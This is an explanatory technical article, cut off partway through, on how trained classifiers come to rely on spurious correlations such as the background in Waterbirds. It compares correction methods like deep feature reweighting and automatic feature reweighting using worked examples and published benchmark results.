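# Correcting spurious correlations in trained classifiers, and comparing methods that use different amounts of unbiased data

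## What is reliance on a spurious correlation, and how is it measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on examples labeled with the right answer. Training data often contain a cue that goes with the label but has no bearing on the true answer. Researchers call this pattern a spurious correlation. For example, photographs of ducks usually have water in the background, so a classifier can score well by detecting the water. It will then tend to mislabel a duck photographed in a wood. The problem is also called shortcut learning, confounding or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's faces.

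The Waterbirds dataset isolates one spurious correlation, between the type of bird in a picture and the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

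A *group* is the set of all examples that share both a class label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. Its 4,795 training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, which break the usual pairing of bird and background.

Some later papers assign these sizes to different groups. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the same four numbers in an order that makes waterbirds on water the largest group and landbirds on water the smallest. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) does the same. The 95% rule fits both assignments, because 3,498 out of 3,682 and 1,057 out of 1,113 both come to 95%. But Sagawa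 and colleagues state that the 56 images are waterbirds on land, which determines the other three sizes, so the order in the later papers is reversed. The minority groups are the same pair either way, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) confirms. The reversal changes which group is the rarest and makes waterbirds the more common class, although landbirds are 77% of the training images.

### The correlation and the reliance

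A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a classifier trained on it does not use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a property of the input that is irrelevant to solving the task as intended, even if the correlation is perfect. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. In Waterbirds, the bird is the *core feature*, which determines the true label, and the background is the *spurious feature*. If the task were to name the habitat, the roles would swap.

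Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water than other birds. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Collecting more pictures in the same way doesn't remove either kind.

To see where reliance sits in a model, it helps to split the network in two. The usual choice for Waterbirds is ResNet-50, an image network that starts from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All its layers except the last form the *feature extractor*, which turns an image $x$ into a list of 2,048 numbers, $\phi(x)$. (The field calls these numbers features too, though a single one need not correspond to anything nameable like "water".) The *last linear layer* then computes a score for each class $y$ as a weighted sum,

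$$s_y(x) = w_y \cdot \phi(x) + b_y,$$

and the class with the highest score is the answer. The background can affect the answer only if $\phi(x)$ carries information about it and the weights $w_y$ put that information to use. Deep feature reweighting, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, changes only those last weights.

### Why standard training picks up the cue

Standard training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Writing $n_g$ for the size of group $g$, $n$ for the total and $L_g$ for the average loss within the group, the quantity that ERM minimizes is

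$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i)=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g .$$

Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795 in this sum, a little over 1%. A classifier that predicts the bird type from the background alone is right on 4,555 of the training images and wrong on the 240 minority images.

A large network can also drive the loss on those 240 images to zero, which makes the failure easy to miss. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 by ordinary ERM, it classified every training image correctly, including those in minority groups, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 60.0%. The network had in effect memorized the exceptions. ERM also did badly on the rare groups when the network could not memorize them. With a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorizing, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on new ones.

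Networks can rely on the background even though the bird predicts the label perfectly. The common explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks trained by ERM to use whichever predictive feature is easiest to fit. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives background textures, colour casts and watermarks as typical examples of such features. Kirichenko and colleagues demonstrated the bias with images made of two stacked pictures, a test adapted from 2020 work by Shah and colleagues. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, the bottom half shows something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck, and only the bottom half determines the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the trained network got 0% accuracy on its worst group.

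Simplicity probably doesn't fully explain why networks rely on spurious features. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on Waterbirds to name the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. Mean accuracy was 91.2% and worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, so the network relied on the bird. This should not have happened if backgrounds were simply easier to learn than birds. Steinmann and colleagues note that noise also matters, because a spurious feature can be the better predictor in the data at hand when the core feature is noisier.

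### Overall, average group and worst-group accuracy

Let $a_g$ be the share of test examples in group $g$ that the classifier gets right. Overall accuracy is the mean of the $a_g$ weighted by group size, *average group accuracy* (AGA) is their unweighted mean, and *worst-group accuracy* (WGA) is the smallest of them. The table shows all three measures for a made-up classifier and for a rule that uses only the background, assuming the test images have the same mix of groups as the training set.

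| | Images | Made-up classifier | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 75% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 55% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 95% | 100% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 4,795 | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| **AGA** | | 81.0% | 50.0% |
| **WGA** | | 55.0% | 0% |

The made-up classifier's overall accuracy is (3,498 × 0.99 + 184 × 0.75 + 56 × 0.55 + 1,057 × 0.95) / 4,795, or 96.7%. A reader couldn't tell from this figure that the classifier is right on only 55% of waterbirds in a forest, barely better than a coin toss. If it had misclassified all 56 of them, its overall accuracy would still be 96.0%.

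The clearest sign of reliance is a gap in accuracy between two groups of the same class. The made-up classifier gets 95% of waterbirds right on water but 55% on land, even though the birds are of the same kind. A low worst-group accuracy (WGA) alone could also mean that one group is harder to classify.

Researchers differ on which measure to prioritize. Sagawa and colleagues focus on WGA. Delzer and Bender use AGA as their main measure because, they argue, it assumes nothing about how important each group is. AGA can be fairly high even when accuracy on one group is poor, as with the 81.0% above. WGA is low whenever accuracy on any group is low, but it depends on a single group, often the one with the fewest test images, so it varies more by chance. Both measures require *group labels* on the test data, which are annotations of the group each example belongs to.

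"Average accuracy" in a paper does not always mean AGA. The Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues average the group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the skewed training set. Their 97.3% for ordinary ERM corresponds to the overall accuracy in the table.

### Why ordinary validation misses it

Developers normally set aside some of their data as a validation set and use it for *model selection*, which means choosing training settings and deciding when to stop. If they draw this set at random from the same source, it has the same 95% pairing, so the background-only rule scores 95% on it too. A model can then have high average accuracy but low worst-group accuracy, as Sagawa and colleagues found. Their ERM models had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% with ordinary training, 95.7% and 21.3% with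 the strong penalty, and 93.8% and 6.7% after a single pass through the data.

Group labels on the validation set help if the set has enough minority examples to give a useful estimate of accuracy on them. In most of the datasets that Delzer and Bender built to imitate scarce medical data, a validation set of 200 images contains only two from a minority group, so accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

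Tuning is much easier on Waterbirds because its validation set, like its test set, splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a validation set in ordinary use would be skewed, which would make tuning harder and noisier. A method tuned on Waterbirds has therefore benefited from data in which the background does not predict the class.

### The other standard datasets

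CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are correlated with the contradiction label. In only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples does an entailed sentence contain such a word.

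CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group of people, such as women, Muslims or Black people. Based on counts from Kirichenko and colleagues, 58% of toxic training comments contain such a mention, compared with 38% of non-toxic ones. This correlation is much weaker than the one in Waterbirds.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ERM classifiers on all four datasets and measured the following test accuracies:

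| Dataset | Mean accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 65.9% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% | 55.6% |

Their 74.9% on Waterbirds is well above Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0% for nominally the same method on the same data. With a tenfold stronger weight penalty, they got 24.1%. A method's reported improvement over ERM therefore depends a good deal on whose ERM result is the baseline, which affects how far benchmark rankings can be trusted.

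The same failure occurs outside benchmarks. In a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, which Kirichenko and colleagues cite, networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so a network could predict it passably well by identifying the hospital instead of using signs of disease in the lungs.

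### Correcting a classifier that already exists

One response is to train a robust classifier from the start. Sagawa and colleagues' group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does this by minimizing the loss of the worst group, $\max_g L_g$, instead of the average loss. In their tuned comparison on Waterbirds, it raised WGA from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example and a full training run.

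Correction instead starts with a classifier already trained with ERM, the *base model*, and modifies it. This suits cases where someone discovers the cue only after training. A correction may change only the last layer, suppress one direction in the features, or continue training the network on additional images. Correction overlaps with robust training. For example, Delzer and Bender apply group DRO, a robust training method, to classifiers that are already trained, to compare it with the other corrections.

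Whatever the method, the base model and its training data are not enough. Something has to supply the information that the background is the wrong thing to use, and methods differ greatly in what they take for this purpose:

- Extra examples, preferably *held-out* ones that played no part in training the base model. The most useful form is a *group-balanced set*, with equally many examples from every group, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.
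- Group labels, for all the training data in group DRO and for a smaller set in deep feature reweighting.
- Labels for the cue alone, within one class, from which some methods estimate the direction in the features that encodes it.
- Judgements by an expert, or by an unbiased model standing in for one, on whether an artificially altered image still belongs to its original class.

Model selection can also require group labels. *Just Train Twice* needs none on the training data, because it uses the examples that a first model gets wrong as stand-ins for the minority groups. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that it and several similar methods choose their settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which can't be computed without group labels.

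## Why can retraining the last layer remove the reliance?

Retraining the last layer can help only if the features $\phi(x)$ already describe the bird well enough to classify it, even in a network whose predictions depend mostly on the background. Shah and colleagues' work on simplicity bias suggested that they might not, because a network may ignore a harder feature altogether. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore examined what biased networks had learned.

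### What a biased network has learned

They first trained ResNet-50 by ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images, dropping the minority images to make the 100% version. They trained a fourth network only on birds against plain grey backgrounds. They then tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against grey.

| Training images | WGA, ordinary test images | WGA, birds on grey |
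|---|---|---|
| 50% match | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.6% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

At 95% correlation, removing the background raises WGA by 20 points, to within 2 points of the network trained without backgrounds. The 100% row is more surprising, because that network's training images gave it no reason to prefer the bird to the background. Its WGA on ordinary images is worse than guessing, yet it classifies birds on grey about as well as the other networks do. The last layers had not yet been retrained, so they must already have given the bird features useful weights, but on ordinary images the background outweighed those features.

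The same thing happened in the reversed task of naming the background. Removing the birds from the test images raised WGA from 77.4% to 93.1% at 95% correlation, and from 36.1% to 92.7% at 100%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the class scores for a whole image with the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two partial scores added up to roughly the full score. So evidence from the bird and evidence from the background pass through the network almost separately, and the last layer adds them together. This is a favourable case for correction, because new weights in that layer can remove the background's contribution and keep the bird's.

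These networks had started from ImageNet weights, which may be why they could recognize birds even though their training hadn't required it. The experiment with two stacked pictures, known as Dominoes, used a smaller network that started from random weights. Each image had a 0 or 1 in the top half and a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck in the bottom half. The top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

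Blanking out the top half is not a clean test here, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a blank looks more like a 1. The network could still be classifying by the top half. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used decoding, which meant freezing the network and fitting a logistic regression to its features on a group-balanced set. If a linear classifier can classify the bottom half from these features, a new last layer can too.

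At 95% and 99% correlation, decoding worked on all three datasets and came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100% the results were mixed, and interpreting them requires a comparison with a control network trained only on the digits. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but decoding the bottom half from the control network's features gave 92.5% for 7 against 9, 92.1% for coats against dresses and 61.4% for cars against trucks.

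Decoding from the network with 100% correlation reached 99% accuracy for 7 against 9, well above the control. It failed for cars and trucks, where accuracy was about the same as the control's 61.4%. Decoding was accurate for coats and dresses, but no better than the control. Even features learned from digits can separate coats from dresses, so this result doesn't show that the network had learned anything about clothes.

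There is therefore good evidence that biased networks still learn the core feature when at least a few training examples break the correlation. One percent was enough in these experiments. Without such examples, whether networks learn the core feature depends on how hard it is to learn. Hermann and Lampinen, whose 2020 work Kirichenko and colleagues discuss, also built synthetic datasets on which networks failed to represent some predictive features.

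### A worked example with two cues

A small calculation shows how a classifier can know the core feature and still get every minority example wrong. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, equally often. A core cue $c$ agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a spurious cue $s$ agrees with it 95% of the time. Both cues also take the values $+1$ and $-1$, and they are independent given the label. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of the label:

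$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)}=c\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}+s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.20\,c+2.94\,s .$$

Logistic regression finds these weights if it has enough data, because they minimize the average loss. The table shows the classifier's scores for examples whose true label is $+1$, so a positive score means a correct answer.

| Core cue | Spurious cue | Share of examples | Score |
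|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.5% | +5.14 |
| Wrong | Right | 9.5% | +0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | 4.5% | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5% | −5.14 |

Whenever the cues disagree, the classifier's prediction follows the spurious one. Accuracy is 95% overall, 100% in the majority groups and 0% in the minority groups. Someone who saw only the predictions would conclude that the classifier had never learned the core cue, but that cue has a weight of 2.20.

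No rule based on these two cues can exceed 95% accuracy on data with this mix of groups, so the rule ERM learned is already as accurate as possible on that data. Getting different weights requires changing the data.

In a group-balanced set, the spurious cue agrees with the label half the time, so its weight becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$, while the core weight stays at 2.20. The classifier now follows only the core cue and is right 90% of the time in every group. On data with the original mix, overall accuracy drops from 95% to 90% because the spurious cue was informative there. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) had a similar effect on Waterbirds, where it raised WGA from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered accuracy at the training mix from 98.1% to 94.2%.

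Fresh data from the same source would not have helped, because fitting to it gives 2.20 and 2.94 again. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found the same with real networks. Last-layer retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but it gave large gains when the balance was better.

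The example gives the core cue the same strength in every image, but some real photographs show a duck far more clearly than others. When the evidence from the bird is stronger than 19 to 1, it outweighs a misleading background, which is why ERM gets many minority images right instead of none.

### The steps of deep feature reweighting

DFR applies this idea to all 2,048 features at once. Kirichenko and colleagues proceed as follows when the extra data come from the validation set:

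1. Train the base model by ERM on all the training data, without group labels. (They did choose its learning rate and weight penalty by WGA on the validation set.)
2. Run every image through the network once and store $\phi(x)$.
3. Build a balanced set by keeping all examples of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 images in its smallest group, so the balanced set has 532.
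4. Shift and scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the balanced set, and apply the same shift and scale to the test images.
5. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one by regularized logistic regression.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with ten random balanced subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes, labels $y_i=\pm1$ and a single weight vector $w$, step 5 minimizes

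$$\sum_i \ln\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\,(w\cdot\phi(x_i)+b)}\right)+\frac{1}{C}\sum_j |w_j| .$$

The second term is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so drops features that don't help. It is needed because the balanced set is small. With 532 examples and 2,048 weights, an unpenalized fit could separate the classes perfectly using accidental patterns. Step 4 scales the features partly because a feature with a small numerical range needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty would penalize that weight heavily.

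Averaging the weights in step 6 is safe because the last layer is linear, so the averaged weights give the average of the ten scores. Averaging lets the method use more of the majority data. Ten draws of 133 from the 467 landbirds on land in the validation set cover about 96% of them on average. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 182 images and the largest 8,535, ten draws cover only about 19% of the largest group. The minority examples are the same in every subset, so averaging more subsets doesn't add minority data.

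The strength $C$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 1. They fitted on half of the validation set, measured WGA on the other half, and then refitted on the full set with the best value. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) uses one half for fitting and the other only for model selection.

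An alternative to step 3 is to keep all the held-out data and sample from each group equally often. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this too and got a WGA on CelebA of 67.7%, against 88.3% when they discarded examples. They concluded that discarding works much better, but later results make that doubtful. LaBonte and colleagues reached 87.0% on the same dataset by sampling groups equally often. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) reports up to 86% with a related approach that weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. The 67.7% is probably due more to how Kirichenko and colleagues set up their variant than to any need to discard data.

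But the relative weights of the features have to change. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a method that Kang and colleagues designed in 2019 for rare classes. It learns only one scaling factor per class. Its worst-group accuracy was 40.0% on Waterbirds and 35.6% on CelebA, below the base model on both.

### Results on the benchmarks in 2022

The table gives the WGA that Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022. For ERM, Just Train Twice (JTT) and group DRO, they copied two published figures each instead of rerunning the methods. The first figure comes from the paper that introduced JTT, and the second from a 2021 study by Idrissi and colleagues.

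| Method | Group labels on training data | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | Tuning | 72.6% / 85.5% | 47.2% / 79.7% |
| JTT | No | Tuning | 86.7% / 85.6% | 81.1% / 75.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Tuning | 91.4% / 87.1% | 88.9% / 86.9% |
| DFR on training data | Yes | Tuning | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| DFR on validation data | No | Tuning and fitting | 92.9% | 88.3% |

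DFR on validation data matches group DRO without group labels on the training data, and the correction is just a logistic regression. The size of its lead depends on which published figures are used. On Waterbirds, DFR is ahead of group DRO by either 1.5 or 5.8 points, and the two published figures for ERM on CelebA differ by more than 30 points.

DFR also fitted weights to the validation images, which ERM, JTT and group DRO used only for tuning. This extra data matters most on Waterbirds, whose validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, compared with 56 and 184 in the training set. On CelebA, by contrast, DFR fitted weights to only 182 blond men, while group DRO trained on 1,387. DFR still came within a point of the higher group DRO figure.

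One other method in the comparison, Spread Spurious Attribute (2022), had the same information as DFR on validation data. It uses the validation group labels to infer the missing group labels on the training data, then trains a robust network. It got 89.0% on Waterbirds, where DFR did better, and 89.8% on CelebA, where DFR did slightly worse.

Much of the benefit comes from training on group-balanced data, whichever layers are trained. Idrissi and colleagues trained an entire network by ERM on a group-balanced subset of the training data (224 images for Waterbirds) and got 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA. DFR is attractive because it works on an existing classifier without retraining the whole network.

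WGA after DFR also doesn't depend much on how biased the original classifier is. Kirichenko and colleagues trained base models on Waterbirds with eight combinations of settings. The models' WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The model that started at 76.5% reached 89.5%, slightly below the 90.1% reached by one that started at 66.4%. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can have low WGA and still have good bird features.

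DFR helps less evenly on text. LaBonte and colleagues' version of DFR got a WGA of 81.8% on CivilComments, about 20 points above an ERM baseline's 61.4%, but its 70.8% on MultiNLI was less than 2 points above the baseline's 69.2%. The baseline sampled the classes equally often and trained on the held-out data as well.

### Why the set should be held out

A balanced set can come from the training data, provided they have group labels. It is tempting to do this, because it requires no new examples. Kirichenko and colleagues compared reused and held-out data under both ways of balancing:

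| Balancing | Data for the last layer | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | Reused training data | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Equal sampling | Held-out validation data | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Discarding examples | Reused training data | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Discarding examples | Held-out validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Held-out data did better in all four comparisons. The Waterbirds figures are hard to interpret because the validation set there also has more minority images. CelebA is a fairer test because its validation set has nearly the same mix of groups as the training set. A balanced CelebA set has 5,548 images when drawn from the training data and only 728 when drawn from the validation data, but the smaller, held-out set still did 7.6 points better.

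Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation is that the base model was already trained on the reused examples. It learned to classify the rare ones correctly, partly by memorizing them, so its features for those images differ from its features for new images from the same group. A last layer fitted to the features of the reused images then has to work on the different features of new images. When they plotted the features along the two main directions of variation, the minority groups in the reused data were visibly displaced from the same groups in the test data, while held-out minority images lined up with the test images.

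They also trained base models without the minority groups, then fit the last layer on the withheld images together with ordinary training images. On CelebA, this gave a WGA of 89.0%, compared with 80.7% when the base model had already been trained on the images of blond men. The balanced sets used to fit the last layer were the same size and came from the same source, so this is the best evidence that the base model's prior exposure to the minority images lowers WGA after retraining. The base model in this experiment had a WGA of 21.7% before the correction.

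On Waterbirds, however, withholding the minority images gave 89.9%, no better than the 90.2% from reused data, although the explanation predicts a gain there too. Kirichenko and colleagues describe reuse as inferior on Waterbirds, but their figures show this only in comparison with the larger validation set.

The gradient of the logistic loss shows why memorized examples have so little to teach. Let $p$ be the probability that the current last layer assigns to the true label of an example. The loss is $-\ln p$, and a step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

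$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial w}=(1-p)\,y\,\phi(x).$$

The factor $1-p$ determines how strongly an example affects the weights. For a memorized example whose true label gets a probability of $p=0.999$, the factor is 0.001. In the two-cue setup, a minority example with a correct core cue has a score of −0.75, so $p=0.32$ and the factor is 0.68. Its effect on the weights is about 680 times that of the memorized example if their features are of similar size.

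Suppose a network had memorized its training images, as Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary ERM network had, and assigned a probability of 0.999 to the correct label for each of 224 training images reused as a balanced Waterbirds set. Their factors would sum to 0.22, a third of the pull of that single unfamiliar example. Balancing the set would change almost nothing, because each image would still contribute very little.

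For the two-cue classifier with its original weights, the average pull on the spurious weight over a balanced held-out set is about −0.34, a large pull toward zero. Majority examples pull the weight up only slightly because the classifier already gets them right, while minority examples pull it down strongly. The average pull reaches zero when the spurious weight reaches zero.

Strictly, this argument applies only to training that continues from the existing last layer. DFR discards that layer and starts again, and at zero weights every example has $p=0.5$ and equal influence. The starting point also doesn't affect the final result, because the penalized loss is convex. This probably partly explains why DFR works as well as it does on reused data. But the memorized images still have features that make them easy to classify, so the new layer can fit them without learning what would work on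 new minority images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the fit on reused data did poorly on minority groups unless they also tuned the relative weight of the two classes, trying ratios of up to 1,000 to 1.

Even limited memorization can matter. Hill and colleagues first tested a more extreme hypothesis, called neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink to nearly a single point by the end of training, while those of held-out examples stay spread out. This did not seem to happen within the usual number of training epochs on any of the four benchmark datasets. They attribute the success of last-layer retraining mainly to better group balance in the held-out set.

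For practical use, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend collecting a group-balanced validation set and using it both for tuning and for fitting the last layer.

### How many examples does it take?

The smallest group limits the size of a balanced set, however much data there is in total. The table shows this limit for each of the four validation sets, calculated from the group sizes that LaBonte and colleagues list.

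| Dataset | Validation examples | Smallest group | Balanced set | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 133 | 532 | 44% |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 182 | 728 | 4% |
| CivilComments | 45,180 | 2,111 | 8,444 | 19% |
| MultiNLI | 82,462 | 613 | 3,678 | 4% |

The balanced set has the same number of images from each of the four groups, so the smallest group, blond men, limits its size. Adding 100 images of blond men to CelebA would let the balanced set grow by 400 images, while doubling the number of images of blond women would not enlarge it.

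In these experiments, accuracy seems to depend only weakly on the size of the smallest group. On CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues got 87.0% with half of the validation set, which included about 91 blond men. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% with all 182 blond men in the validation set, and 89.0% with the 1,387 that they had withheld from the base model. Accuracy therefore rose by 2 points as the group grew fifteenfold, while repeated runs of one method typically vary by about 1 point. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 89.9% with a smallest group of 56, 92.4% with about 66, and 92.9% with 133. These runs also differ in other ways, such as the base model and the type of penalty, so they give only a rough idea of the effect of size.

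LaBonte and colleagues also varied the number of worst-group examples while keeping the total constant, by starting from a balanced set and swapping worst-group examples for others of the same class. On CelebA, for example, they replaced blond men with blond women, going from 92 blond men down to 23. Averaged over the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples brought 67% of the total gain in WGA over ERM. On Waterbirds, the results became inconsistent with fewer than ten worst-group images.

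The two-cue example suggests why a few examples can be enough. With $n$ examples in each of the four groups, the standard error of the fitted spurious weight is roughly $1/\sqrt{0.36\,n}$, or 0.14 for 133 per group and 0.37 for 20. The spurious weight only has to stay below the core weight of 2.20, so 20 examples per group are plenty. But a real last layer has thousands of weights, and in a small set some features will correlate with the label by chance. The penalty has to limit the effect of these chance correlations, which becomes harder as the set shrinks.

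One can sometimes get around the limit by making examples. Kirichenko and colleagues used an existing version of ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, in which the backgrounds had been randomly swapped. This version provides up to 45,000 training images whose background is unrelated to the object, so nobody has to find rare photographs. They retrained the last layer of a standard ImageNet network on random subsets of these images, varying the subset size. A baseline last layer fitted to the ordinary images scored 92% on objects without a background but 86% on objects with a random one.

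Retraining on the swapped images improved accuracy on unusual backgrounds. Changing the background now left the prediction unchanged for 92.4% of images, up from 87.5%. The retrained classifier still relied somewhat on the background. On images with mismatched backgrounds, it named the background's class instead of the object's 11.2% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the baseline.

Adding more examples also doesn't help with a cue that those examples don't vary. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, even using all 45,000 images with swapped backgrounds brought only a small improvement, because the renditions differ from ImageNet's pictures mostly in ways other than background.

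## What if there is no group-balanced set?

Drawing the same number of held-out examples from every group requires knowing which group each example belongs to. These group labels are often unavailable. The spurious feature may be unknown, or labelling it for thousands of images may be too expensive.

DFR uses group labels twice, to fit the last layer and to choose the strength of its penalty. A method can train without group labels and still use them to choose its settings, as Just Train Twice does. Many methods described as needing no group labels still choose their settings by WGA on group-labelled validation data.

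### Making a few group labels go further

At about the same time, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) introduced a method similar to DFR, classifier retraining on independent splits (CROIS), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. CROIS trains the base model by ERM without group labels, then refits the last layer on separate data with group labels. It refits the layer with group DRO instead of balancing the data. It uses half of the validation set for refitting and the other half for model selection, so in this form it needs as many group labels as DFR.

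CROIS also works with far fewer validation labels. With all of them, it got a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA. With 5% of them, about 60 images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA, it still got 87.8% and 87.3%, although these runs took extra tuning.

Nguyen and colleagues also took group labels from the training data, using 30% of it to refit the last layer and the rest to train the base model. WGA was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 90.6% on CelebA. When they refitted the last layer on the data used to train the base model, WGA was 75.2% and 69.2%, which is further evidence for keeping the two sets separate.

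In the same setting, group DRO scored 9 points higher on Waterbirds and 14 points higher on MultiNLI than balancing the groups by discarding examples. The Waterbirds result is unsurprising, because 30% of the training data contains only about 17 waterbirds on land, so discarding leaves a balanced set of about 68 images.

Another option is to use the few labels to guess the rest. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict the spurious feature, such as the gender of the person in a CelebA portrait. The network learns from the labelled examples and from its own high-confidence predictions on unlabelled ones. Group DRO then trains a new classifier on the full training set, using the predicted groups.

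Confident predictions come mostly from the large groups. With 5% of CelebA's validation labels, which include only eight blond men, a single confidence threshold selected 45,897 dark-haired women and 712 blond men. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each group, so that each contributed about the same number of examples, between 501 and 716. This raised the network's accuracy on the gender of blond men from 67.8% to 75.7%.

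That was accurate enough for the final classifier to reach a WGA of 86.7% on CelebA and 87.1% on Waterbirds, about 2 points below group DRO with true labels for every training image. The method needed labels for 993 of 182,637 images on CelebA and 4,123 of 288,637 sentence pairs on MultiNLI. Nam and colleagues put the share at 0.6% to 1.5%, depending on the dataset. The method also requires two further rounds of training whole networks, so it is robust training with a small set of labels and does not reuse the existing classifier.

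### Using the base model's mistakes

A held-out example that the base model gets wrong is more likely than others to come from a minority group. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the method of *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, uses these mistakes in place of group labels. It trains the base model on 80% of the training data and refits the last layer on the other 20%, giving example $i$ the weight

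$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}} .$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the base model assigns to the correct class, and $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples of class $y$ in the 20%. The setting $\gamma\ge 0$ controls how much more weight the mistakes get. The 20% must be held out, because a network that has memorized its training images has a $\hat p$ close to 1 for nearly all of them.

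On Waterbirds, the 20% contains about 736 landbirds and 223 waterbirds. Suppose that $\gamma=4.4$, and that the base model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct class for a landbird on land but only 0.10 for a waterbird on land. Before division by the common sum, their weights are

$$\frac{e^{-4.4\times 0.95}}{736}=\frac{0.0153}{736}\approx 0.00002,\qquad \frac{e^{-4.4\times 0.10}}{223}=\frac{0.644}{223}\approx 0.0029 .$$

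The misclassified waterbird is weighted about 139 times as heavily as the landbird. Being misclassified multiplies its weight by 42, and belonging to the rarer class multiplies it by another 3.3. At this value of $\gamma$, each of the four Waterbirds groups gets between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although waterbirds on land are only 1% of the training images.

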